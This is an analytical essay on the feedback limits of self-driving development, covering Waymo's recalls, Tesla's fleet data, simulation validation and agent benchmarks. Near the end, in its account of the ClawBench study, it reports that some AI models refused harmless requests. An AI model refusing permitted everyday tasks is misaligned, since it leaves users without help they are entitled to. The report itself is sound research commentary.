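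In May 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because they might drive onto flooded roads. The company's first remedy was to keep the cars away from the hazard until it had a better solution (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Waymo did the same on freeways, where the problem has lasted longest. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones in California. The company stopped using freeways, filed a recall in June that described more than a dozen such incidents, changed its software and resumed at the end of July. Between 1 October and 9 November its cars entered closed lanes eleven more times. On 6 November one tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic.

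California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department cited the failure of the earlier corrective measures, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo then withdrew from freeways everywhere, though Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it continued to test there with a person behind the wheel. At the end of November, more than six months after the first incidents, Waymo still had no final fix. None of the eleven later incidents caused a collision or an injury.

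Waymo can send new software to every car very quickly. It fixed another fault, in which cars did not stay stopped for police officers' hand signals, before it filed the recall. But learning whether a fix works is slow. Construction zones and school buses are common, and Waymo must have tested its cars on both. Software that passed Waymo's tests still failed on the road, and this happened twice on freeways. This is some of the best evidence for the learning limit, because Waymo has the most driverless experience in the United States and had ample reason to find the faults beforehand.

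### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Two of Waymo's rivals stopped developing self-driving cars after their worst crashes. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver had been watching a video on a phone. Federal investigators found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

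Cruise, which General Motors owned, expanded quickly in San Francisco in 2023. That October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

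Teoh and colleagues count 38 sufficiently serious driverless crashes for Cruise in 2023 and 16 for Waymo. Without Cruise's mileage, these counts don't show that its cars were more dangerous. Over the whole period, the researchers judged Cruise's cars to be the likely main cause in 9 of 41 driverless crashes and Waymo's in 10 of 64. Cruise's share is somewhat higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

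Three companies are too small a sample to show that caution is why Waymo is the one still operating. Waymo drove less than a million driverless miles in its first three years of public service, but it also had a rich parent company, Alphabet, that was willing to wait. A human driver's mistake set off the Cruise crash, and Cruise's dealings with regulators did the company at least as much damage as the crash itself. The comparison does confirm that one crash can stop a company's real-world feedback altogether. California's response to Waymo in 2026 was much narrower, closing the freeways to its cars but leaving the city streets open. Waymo's long record of few injuries may be part of the reason.

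### Does the slow part come only once?

This history can be read as strong support for the limit that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Sixteen years passed between the first DARPA race and a public driverless service, and the service took three more years to reach a substantial size.

Immature methods probably explain part of the delay, since computer vision improved enormously after 2012. Mileage also stayed low for reasons other than danger. A company can drive at much lower risk with a person ready to take over, yet by early 2020 Waymo had driven only about 20 million miles in total, a distance it now covers in about five weeks. If Waymo had lacked only miles, it could have hired more safety drivers.

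The other reading starts from what has happened since 2023. Waymo was in four metropolitan areas at the end of 2024 and in 15 less than two years later. If the cars had needed a long period of learning in each city, Waymo could not have expanded this fast without a surge of crashes in the new places. But Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over the first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, about the same reduction as in older markets. Most of what the cars had learned in Phoenix and San Francisco evidently carried over to new streets.

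Success in ordinary city driving carried over less well to freeways, floods and school buses. The evidence fits one slow phase for each developer while it learns ordinary city driving, then shorter delays of some months whenever the cars meet a new kind of condition. Service can grow elsewhere during those later delays, which is why mileage kept rising while the freeways were closed to the cars. Snow may be the next such condition. The cities in Waymo's safety data get almost none, but the company opened its service in Denver in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). If its cars get through a Denver winter with crash rates like Atlanta's and no new recall, the case for a one-time delay will be much stronger.

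## Does a bigger fleet shorten the wait?

If every developer has to get through one slow phase of learning, a company with more cars might get through it sooner, and Tesla has bet on this. Customers using its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), cover about 50 times as many miles a week as Waymo's robotaxis. Because a person watches the road in each car, Tesla could expand this driving long before the software was safe without supervision. This avoids the safety cap that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, provided that Tesla can learn from supervised miles what it would learn from driverless ones.

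### From a strange event to new software

A car's sensors record far more than the car can upload, so onboard software watches for signs of trouble, called triggers, such as a hard stop, a driver taking over, or a pedestrian moving in a way the system had not predicted. When the software detects one, the car saves and uploads a short recording. People or large AI models label what each object in the recording was and sometimes what the car should have done. Engineers then retrain the driving model on this and similar cases and test the new version on old recordings, in simulation and on closed tracks. If it passes, they release it to a few cars first and to the rest later.

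Waymo has automated much of the search for bad driving. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate AI system, the "Critic", that reviews the millions of miles Waymo's cars drive each week, and tens of billions of simulated miles, so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases.

More cars speed up the beginning and end of this cycle. Doubling the fleet doubles how often it meets a rare event and how quickly a trial release to 1% of the cars gathers miles. Labelling and retraining depend on staff and computing power, so extra cars only add to the recordings waiting to be processed. A bigger fleet also doesn't help much in working out why the software failed.

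| How often the event happens | 4 million miles a week (Waymo) | 200 million (Tesla's customers) | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 10 million miles | every 2.5 weeks | 3 times a day | 14 times a day |
| Once per billion miles | every 4.8 years | every 5 weeks | every week |

A bigger fleet encounters a rare event sooner, but the problem still takes time to fix. Waymo's first, unsuccessful fix for freeway construction zones took about ten weeks. Suppose a successful fix takes just as long. For an event that happens once per 10 million miles, a fleet 50 times the size of Waymo's would cut the total time to encounter and fix it from 12.5 weeks to just over ten. For an event that happens once per billion miles, the total would fall from five years to 15 weeks. A huge fleet therefore helps most with the rarest events. It would hardly help with construction zones and school buses, which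 Waymo's cars already encounter all the time.

Proving that the fix works takes even longer. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300 encounters without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the new software fails in fewer than 1% of such encounters. For the once-per-10-million-mile event, collecting that many would take Waymo's fleet 14 years, Tesla's customers 15 weeks and the billion-mile fleet three weeks. But the shorter times hold only if each encounter shows what the software would have done on its own.

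### What a watching driver hides

A bigger fleet often doesn't shorten the wait when a driver is ready to take over. According to Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with its Full Self-Driving software in use, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Electrek adds that experts have long criticised Tesla's method. Even if the figures are right, they describe the software and the driver together, so the same collision record could come from better or worse software, depending on how many of its mistakes drivers catch. Suppose every major collision starts with a software mistake that the driver fails to catch. If drivers catch 90% of such mistakes, the software makes one every 530,000 miles and would be slightly worse than an average driver on its own. If they catch 99%, it makes one every 53,000 miles and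 would be about twelve times worse.

Records of interventions only partly fill this gap. A driver may take over out of nervousness, or to change lanes sooner, when the car is in no danger. Once the driver has the wheel, nobody sees whether the car would have recovered. Drivers also choose where to switch the system on, so the records cover only those places. Some failures never arise with a person in the driver's seat. At the dark traffic lights in San Francisco, a supervised car would not have had to wait for a remote worker, because its driver would have driven on.

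Waymo has made this into a general argument. It calls improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone "a false summit", according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*. Waymo says a car can drive alone only with a system built for that purpose, tested on closed courses and then hardened by driving with nobody in the car. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour the company with the longest record.

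Waymo relied on safety drivers for years, and its researchers still train models on human driving, which doesn't support the strongest reading of this. It is more defensible to say that a system learns a great deal from supervised miles, but that those miles reveal less and less about the failures that remain.

Tesla's case for a large fleet is that it encounters rare events sooner. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs "roughly 10 billion miles of training data", according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). A fleet the size of Waymo's would take about four years to encounter an event that Tesla's customers encounter every month. Tesla also uses cameras alone. According to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, it broke in 2016 with a nearly two-decade consensus that safe cars need several kinds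 of sensor. Cheap sensors let a company put its system in every car it sells, and a system that does not depend on detailed maps could in principle work anywhere.

Waymo's cars also carry radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers, so each mile yields a fuller record that includes things fog or darkness hid from the cameras. Tesla's software is a single "end-to-end" neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found they did not meet its safety standard at scale. Waymo adds a separate system that checks each planned path and can block it.

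The mileages give some reason to doubt that Tesla mainly lacked data. Musk had earlier suggested that 6 billion miles would be enough. Carscoops reported that Tesla's customers passed 10 billion in May 2026, including 3.7 billion in cities, but privately owned Teslas still needed a driver to supervise them. In October the company promised unsupervised FSD in customers' cars the following year, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). Waymo opened its driverless service after about 20 million miles, whereas Tesla had nearly 6 billion supervised miles some months before it took the monitors out of its first robotaxis. Unless each Waymo mile was hundreds of times as useful for training, something other than mileage was holding Tesla back.

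### Tesla's driverless cars

Tesla's FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's quarterly results. The driverless service is far smaller. In *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 robotaxis in early December. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and Tesla started removing them in January 2026. In September it added the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals.

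Mileage has grown very fast from almost nothing. Tesla reported 380,000 driverless miles in July. It reported a million on 3 September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), and the total was nearly two million by the end of that month. On 2 December the company announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not establish whether these include miles with a monitor on board. If they were all driverless, the cars covered about 8 million miles in nine weeks, four times as many as in all the months before.

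In July, Tesla's head of AI said that the company's 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles had brought "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Companies must report crashes to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and its records show about three driverless Tesla crashes a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September. These counts come from a newsletter critical of Tesla (Motorhead, 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*).

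This evidence doesn't fully support the newsletter's title. Most crashes in the federal reports are minor. If 22% of Tesla's 24 driverless crashes were serious enough to count, as in the IIHS study, there would be about five, or 2.6 per million miles. That is between the study's rates for Waymo and for human drivers, but with so few crashes the true rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 5.8. Motorhead also argues that robotaxi crashes have increased faster than miles. Tesla's mileage figures suggest the opposite for its driverless cars, which had roughly 20 reported crashes per million miles up to July and 10 in August and September. Chance could explain a change of that size.

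Motorhead found from the crash descriptions that a remote worker was steering the car in five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, three of them since January, usually after the car had stopped and could not go on by itself. None of more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a remote worker driving at the time of a crash. Some of Tesla's driverless miles were therefore driven remotely by a person, and the public does not know how many.

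Headlines about the Cybercab also need careful reading. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in its first two months. According to Webtekno's Turkish report, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of the eight happened in driverless service at about 5 miles per hour or less, and the two with injuries happened in tests with a driver on board. For customers' cars, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from partly redacted federal records.

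### What does an extra mile buy?

Researchers have measured how driving models improve with more data and computing power. Such a relationship is called a scaling law. At Waymo, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models on a dataset of 5.6 million miles that safety drivers had driven by hand. Each model saw five seconds of traffic and predicted how eight road users would move over the next eleven. The prediction error L fell with the computing power C used in training:

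L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

Here b is negative, and L∞ is a floor that more computing power does not lower. The researchers then adapted the models to drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time among other road users, some of which reacted to it. A run failed if the car crashed or travelled much more or less far than the human driver had. Failures also declined towards a floor as computing power grew. The researchers suspect this floor comes mainly from the limited dataset, overlapping examples and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models, though people's unpredictability may also contribute.

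Each added mile reduces error by less than the one before. In the researchers' formula, the part of the error due to limited data is B/D^β, where D is the number of training examples. If β were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the data would cut that part by 19%, and halving it would take ten times the data. More data also requires more computing power. The best number of examples grew as C^0.44, where C is computing power, so using ten times as much data efficiently takes nearly 200 times the computing power.

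Two other results suggest that large fleets help. For the same computing power, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model and needed far more data, perhaps because most driving is uneventful. Models also learned from watching other road users. When Baniodeh and colleagues left out the Waymo car's own path, ten miles of watching others were as useful as two to three miles of demonstration. But all the recordings came from Waymo's cars, so this may not hold for data from other vehicles.

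The kind of driving a developer trains on may matter as much as the number of miles. Baniodeh and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that used 30,000 hours of driving. Performance improved as a power law with the amount of data, and also improved a great deal when rare situations made up more of the training set. A large fleet has more rare situations to choose from, so its advantage depends heavily on good triggers. But these studies measure typical errors and simulated failures, so they don't show how many miles it takes to halve the rate of serious crashes on the road.

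### From one city to the next

If experience carries over between cities, a fleet's miles in one city count in the others too. Waymo's rapid expansion since 2024 and its low injury rate over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta suggest that much of that experience carries over. Waymo also reports 94% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed than human drivers would have had over those miles. Its cars had no serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 over that distance, so a fleet no safer than people would have had a 30% chance of having none.

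Waymo's two early crashes in Austin are only weak evidence against carry-over, because a fleet with Waymo's average crash rate would have two or more crashes over that distance about one time in six.

Some of this apparent carry-over comes from preparation. Waymo maps a city in detail before it opens there, and says the maps help it validate the service before the first passenger rides. It also chooses which cities to enter and when.

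Tesla has expanded quickly too. Fort Worth became its seventh city without safety monitors on 2 November, less than ten months after Tesla began removing them in Austin, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), a Chinese news report. All seven cities are in Texas and Florida, which restrict driverless cars less than most states, so the pace reflects looser rules as well as the cars' skill. By the end of September, the cars had averaged only about a third of a million driverless miles per city. Human drivers would have roughly one injury crash over that distance, at the rate in Waymo's areas. If Tesla published its mileage and crashes for each city, outsiders could soon check whether its cars drive as well in Tampa as in Austin.

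## Can simulation replace real driving?

AlphaZero could learn chess in hours because the rules of chess fully determine what each move does, so its simulator was perfect. With an equally good traffic simulator, a company could train self-driving cars on as many computers as it could afford, and crashes would hurt no one. Waymo already simulates tens of billions of miles. The usefulness of those miles depends on how closely the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

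### From recordings to generated worlds

The simplest kind of simulation replays a recording of a real drive and logs what the software would have done at each moment. This is called an open-loop test because the software's choices cannot change the recording. Waymo compares it to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic does not react to the car. The tests are cheap and use real scenes, but they do not show where a small steering error would have led five seconds later.

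*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares the published scores of eight driving systems on an open-loop test and a closed-loop test. The two rankings largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.90, but the collision part of the open-loop score had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop performance. Very cautious systems did well on the recordings used in the open-loop test but lost marks in the closed-loop test for driving slowly or running out of time.

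In hand-built simulators such as CARLA, programmers specify the roads, vehicles, physics and behaviour of other drivers. Engineers can create any situation they think of and repeat it exactly, but only events the programmers allowed for can happen. Newer simulators reconstruct real streets in three dimensions from recordings. Their images look much more like real camera footage, but they degrade when the simulated car strays far from the original route, because no camera recorded what was there.

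In a full closed-loop simulation, the software's decisions move the car, the next images reflect the move, and other road users react to it. Many research simulators omit the reactions. *Lao Siji* (2026) trained openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, in reconstructed scenes where the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may hit it.

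### How a world model generates a rare event

A world model is a neural network that has learned from video what tends to happen next. The Chinese carmaker Xiaomi trained one in three stages, which *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes in detail. In pretraining, the researchers mix a real clip x₀ with random noise x₁:

x_t = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × x₁

They train the network to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the clip to the noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and work backwards to a plausible new clip. One version of the network uses only earlier frames, so it can generate video a moment at a time. A closed-loop simulator needs this because nobody knows the car's next action in advance.

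In the next stage, the researchers add controls for the camera's position and the layout of the scene, and extend the model to as many as seven camera views at once. Finally, they make it fast enough for real-time use by reducing the process of turning noise into an image to two steps. They also train it on its own long outputs, because small errors in one frame otherwise carry over into the next and accumulate.

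Xiaomi's training data included 5.4 million samples of driving, 3.6 million of robots and 3.6 million of general video. Only 78,000 samples, or 0.6%, were specifically meant to teach physical cause and effect, such as clips of vehicle collisions. Rare events are therefore a problem for the simulator as well as for the car. A world model learns from a lot of ordinary driving and very few crashes, so the crashes it generates are probably its least reliable output.

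General video can fill some of the gaps. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which it built from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind had pretrained on a huge variety of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. An engineer can take a recording of an ordinary street, send the car along a different path, move other road users, change the traffic lights or describe the weather in words, and the model generates what the car's sensors would detect. It can also turn a dashcam video from someone else's car into a simulation with lidar. Waymo's simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

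Another example was a flooded suburban street. Yet three months later Waymo issued its recall over flooded roads, so being able to simulate a hazard evidently did not ensure that the cars could handle it.

### Making danger common

If a simulator reproduces traffic faithfully, crashes are as rare in it as on the road, and nearly all the computing power goes into uneventful driving. Importance sampling avoids this waste. The tester makes dangerous events much more common, then gives each crash less weight to compensate. If P(x) is the probability of a simulated trip x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulator, the estimated crash rate over n trips is

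(1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I is 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 if it does not.

Suppose that another driver cuts in dangerously close once every 100,000 miles, that the car crashes in 2% of these cases, and that it never crashes otherwise. The car then crashes once per 5 million miles. Estimating that rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, takes about 30 crashes, or 150 million miles of simulation that reproduces cut-ins at their real frequency. If the simulator instead produces a cut-in every 10 miles, cut-ins are 10,000 times as common, so each crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. In 15,000 miles, the car meets 1,500 cut-ins and crashes about 30 times. Those crashes count as 0.003 of a crash, which again gives a rate of one per 5 million miles.

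Real crashes can depend on many decisions by several drivers, so a tester rarely knows which events to make common. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose them. The cars around the tested vehicle mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments the network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous. During training, each crash brings a penalty that grows with its weight P/q. The network therefore learns to make the kinds of crash that are most likely in real traffic the most frequent in testing, which prevents a rare crash with a very large weight from distorting the estimate.

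Ordinary reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards, failed at a simpler version of this task, in which the network just had to cause as many crashes as possible. It failed because almost every moment of driving is harmless and contains no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and joined up the rest, which is why they call the method "dense". In the simpler task, they removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned.

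The researchers then counted how many tests it took to estimate a crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Tests in ordinary simulated traffic | Tests with the trained network | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
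| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

A real car running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among virtual vehicles on the test tracks. In the 400-metre simulation, crashes were about 20,000 times as common with the trained network as in ordinary simulated traffic, but the two crash rates agreed after reweighting.

Feng and colleagues showed that fast simulation can give the same answer as slow simulation. They had built the slow simulation from recordings of human driving and assumed for that reason that it matched real driving. They varied only the road's shape and the movements of vehicles, leaving out weather and other conditions.

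Later work extended the method. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 test runs in which Autoware's planning software crashed once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The planner had perfect information about its surroundings, so perception errors did not cause the crashes. A crash rate this high points to real faults in the planner even if the exact figure is wrong. But it does not validate the simulator, although the researchers suggest it does. They compared Autoware's simulated crash rate with that of human drivers, not with Autoware's own record on the road.

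### Who checks the simulator?

In the cut-in example, suppose real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulator's builders believed. The car's true crash rate is twice the estimate, but the simulation still produces the original estimate with the same narrow margin of error. Running more simulated miles narrows that margin but doesn't correct the estimate. The same problem arises if real drivers brake more slowly than simulated ones. If the simulator leaves out a danger, reweighting can't account for it.

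Only real data can correct these mistakes, but correcting them may take less data than counting crashes would. Kalra and Paddock's formula requires 96 events to estimate a rate to within 20%. The car in the example would need 480 million miles to have 96 crashes but only 9.6 million to meet 96 cut-ins. Cut-ins depend mostly on other drivers, so supervised miles count too, and the data remain largely valid after a software update. Simulation could therefore reduce the real driving needed fiftyfold, provided it correctly estimates the share of cut-ins that end in a crash, which is 2% in the example. That share depends on how the car and other people respond to each other.

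*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues against relying on simulation to prove safety, because validating the simulator is as hard as validating the driving software itself. In the paper's example, a simulator predicts the accident rate of one version of the software almost perfectly. The developer then changes the software, and with a probability of 10⁻⁸ the new version makes a strange move that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. Because the old version never made that move, the simulator could have passed every check and still be wrong about how people react to it. The paper's target is an accident probability of 10⁻⁹, so this fault alone would produce a probability ten times the target.

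This is right as an argument about guarantees, but it is a weaker reason to ignore simulation. Most updates change a car's behaviour only a little, so people's reactions to the new version will mostly resemble those the developer has already recorded. The objection is strongest after a major redesign and for safety targets far beyond human performance. The authors worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and used the paper to propose their own alternative, a set of formal rules for safe driving.

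### How well do simulated results match the road?

One recent result is encouraging for ordinary driving. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared how the same planning software performed on real camera images and on simulated versions of them. The positions the software planned to reach four seconds later differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and its decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0% of frames. This tests the images well but not how traffic reacts, because the other road users in this simulator follow their recorded paths.

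The wider literature has the same gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. These differences can cause a simulator to miss real faults, which creates false confidence, or to produce failures that would never happen on the road. Only 61 of the studies reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: what the sensors detect, how the software behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe. A study that measures only image quality, for instance, cannot show whether a simulated crash would have happened on the road. The review also cites cases in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system.

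Developers increasingly use simulated driving for training as well as testing. Recordings of good human drivers seldom show how to recover from a bad position. In a closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions affect what happens next, the car gets into bad positions through its own mistakes and can practise recovering. It may also learn habits that work only in the simulator, such as pulling out in front of simulated drivers who always brake. Testing it in the same simulator would not reveal this problem.

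### Waabi's trucks

Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving trucks, has made the strongest claims for simulation. In *Simulator realism*, Waabi's founder, Urtasun (2025), distinguishes three uses of simulation, each requiring a better simulator than the last: catching software bugs, finding the situations in which a system fails, and providing evidence for a safety case. She told Tech Brew (2025) that if a company proves its simulator is realistic, it can show that its technology is safe with less real driving.

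To measure realism, Waabi recreates a moment from a real drive in its simulator, lets the same software drive on from there, and compares the simulated path with the real one. TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* reports that the company does this for many thousands of snippets of about 20 seconds, because no simulator can reproduce complex traffic for much longer. The score is

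(1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reports that its driving simulator is 99.7% realistic. Raquel Urtasun, the company's chief executive, said this means that when a truck travels 30 metres, the simulator can predict where everything will be to within 10 centimetres. She called the result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving.

TTNews also quotes Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the self-driving company Wayve, who called the match a strong result but said its significance was unclear without technical details. He added that vehicles on real roads still face spontaneous interactions that simulation may not fully reproduce.

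The score is also an average, so it can be high despite failures that matter. If the simulator's error were 0.25% in 9,990 snippets and 50% in the other ten, the score would still be 99.7%, even though those ten might be the dangerous ones. Because every snippet comes from a real drive, the score is also little evidence of how well the simulator reproduces dangers that Waabi's trucks have never met.

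Waabi's record on the road is not yet enough to tell whether simulation can replace real driving. Early in 2025 the company planned to remove the humans from its trucks by the end of that year. Its trucks drove with nobody on board that October, but only on a closed course, according to Waabi's *From closed course to public roads the path to driverless*. BetaKit's *Waabi's self-driving system now powers Volvo's new autonomous truck* reported Urtasun as saying that an observer would stay in the cab on public roads until a truck with fully redundant hardware was ready. In September 2026 Waabi's chief operating officer, Lior Ron, said the driving system was ready and the company was waiting for Volvo to finish validating the truck, according to *Waabi COO says company's autonomous trucks are ready for deployment* (2026).

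The trucks began hauling freight for a customer between Dallas and Houston in October 2026, still with an observer in the driver's seat (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas*, 2026). By December they were also delivering materials to a data centre project in West Texas (*Waabi's autonomous trucks are now delivering cement for data centres in Texas*, 2026). Waabi's older rival Aurora had launched its second generation of driverless trucks by July (Truck News, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks, targets production scale-up*, 2026).

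If Waabi's explanation is right, the truck caused the delay, not a lack of road miles. That would fit the company's case for simulation, but it would also show that a driving simulator does not shorten the slow work of validating brakes, steering and backup systems. Waabi also says that a truck drove a 300-mile route with no earlier practice runs in simulation (Forbes Italia's *Il camion di questa azienda canadese guida da solo su strade sconosciute*, 2026). By the rule of three, a trip of that length without a failure shows only that failures are rarer than about one in 100 miles.

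### Learning, testing and proof

Simulation already shortens testing a great deal. A developer can run each new release through a huge library of difficult situations before any car uses it. An imperfect simulator is still useful for this, because it can reveal real faults even if its crash rates are wrong, and checking a false alarm takes only an engineer's time.

Simulation shortens learning when the developer knows what to practise. Waymo's engineers can generate thousands of variations of an event that its fleet meets only once in several years, working from a single recording or even a good description. They still have to learn from real driving which situations they have overlooked and which fixes do not work. Waymo's repeated failures in freeway construction zones, despite its simulated driving, suggest that this can take months.

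Simulation helps least with proof, although it can help to measure common outcomes. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) run the same situations in reality and in simulation and measure how closely the results correlate. They then use many extra simulations to correct for chance in the small real sample. With unlimited simulation, the number of real tests needed falls to 1 − ρ² of the original, where ρ is the correlation. That is 19% at a correlation of 0.9 but 75% at 0.5. They note that the method estimates average performance and that rare extremes need separate work. The method could not be used directly for deaths, because in a fleet with almost no deaths there is nothing to correlate.

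For deaths, simulation can only strengthen the case a company makes before its cars drive. Under Zhao and colleagues' Bayesian method, a company that is already 90% confident that its car meets a very ambitious target needs only a quarter as many miles without a death. A simulator could justify that much confidence only if its earlier predictions had come true. A company could build a record of accurate predictions by publishing the simulator's predicted crash rate before opening in each new city. At Waymo's average rate, the first 5 million miles in a city would bring only three or four injury crashes, so it would take many cities to distinguish a good prediction from a lucky one.

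## Can general training stand in for experience in the field?

A traffic simulator helps with one kind of work, and someone has to build it first. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has described a more general way around slow feedback. Developers would train AI systems in areas where practice is easy to get, such as games and code, and rely on transfer, meaning that the skills learned there also improve work for which examples are scarce. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation, Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about how much this could achieve.

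In Cotra's illustration of what AI companies seem to be attempting, ten million rounds of practice on video games might mean that a system needs only 10,000 examples of real work, instead of 10 million, to become a lawyer or a machine-learning engineer. She chose round numbers and was not estimating the actual effect, but a thousandfold reduction would remove most of the learning limit. If 100 employees each supplied one example per working day, they would collect 10,000 in about five months, while 10 million would take them 400 years.

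Cotra also doubts that AI systems need huge amounts of data for each step up in reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%. They may lack just one or two skills, such as noticing and correcting their own errors and learning from few examples. Once those skills reach human level, reliability might follow without all that data. She considers this dangerous because companies could build such a system mostly through internal use and simulation, giving the public little warning, and because harmful uses would face fewer restraints than helpful ones.

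Narayanan agrees that software can learn to handle unusual cases without programmers writing a rule for each. But he thinks much of this learning has to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks. He also separates the difficulty of collecting data from the harm that errors cause. He suggests that AI research tools became useful before shopping agents did because research tools write reports and don't take costly actions. He gives a toy example of missing context, in which he plays rock-paper-scissors with chatbots and always wins because he lets them go first. When he asked one why he was so good at it, it replied that he must be good at reading robot minds, not that it had gone first.

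Cotra proposed three results that might change Narayanan's mind, and he agreed that each would shift his view. One was a fairly general assistant that could send email and book flights well enough that people wanted to use it. Another was a dependable agent that was slow and expensive because it checked everything three times, which he said would be "super convincing". The third was AI companies letting their own systems lead teams and move large sums of money. Narayanan also suggested a real-world skill developed purely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.

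### Can an assistant book a trip dependably?

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Meta that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up its assistant, Muse, within six weeks of its launch. Many connected their email and calendars. The demand that Narayanan described exists, but the measured success rates of such assistants are far too low for people to depend on them.

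*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks on live websites, such as making purchases and reservations. The researchers' software blocked the final request, so no real order went through. The best model completed 33.3% of the tasks, and no model completed more than 30.8% of the travel tasks. Some failures had little to do with ability, because websites blocked the agents as bots and some models refused harmless requests. The results date from April 2026, and newer models may do much better.

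Koc and colleagues tested newer models in November. They based 100 tasks on patterns in more than 10 million real requests and gave the agents realistic collections of files, emails and calendars, some of them outdated or misleading. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 62.5% of attempts. The agents used saved files and simulated applications, so the test did not cover tasks on live websites, such as booking a flight.

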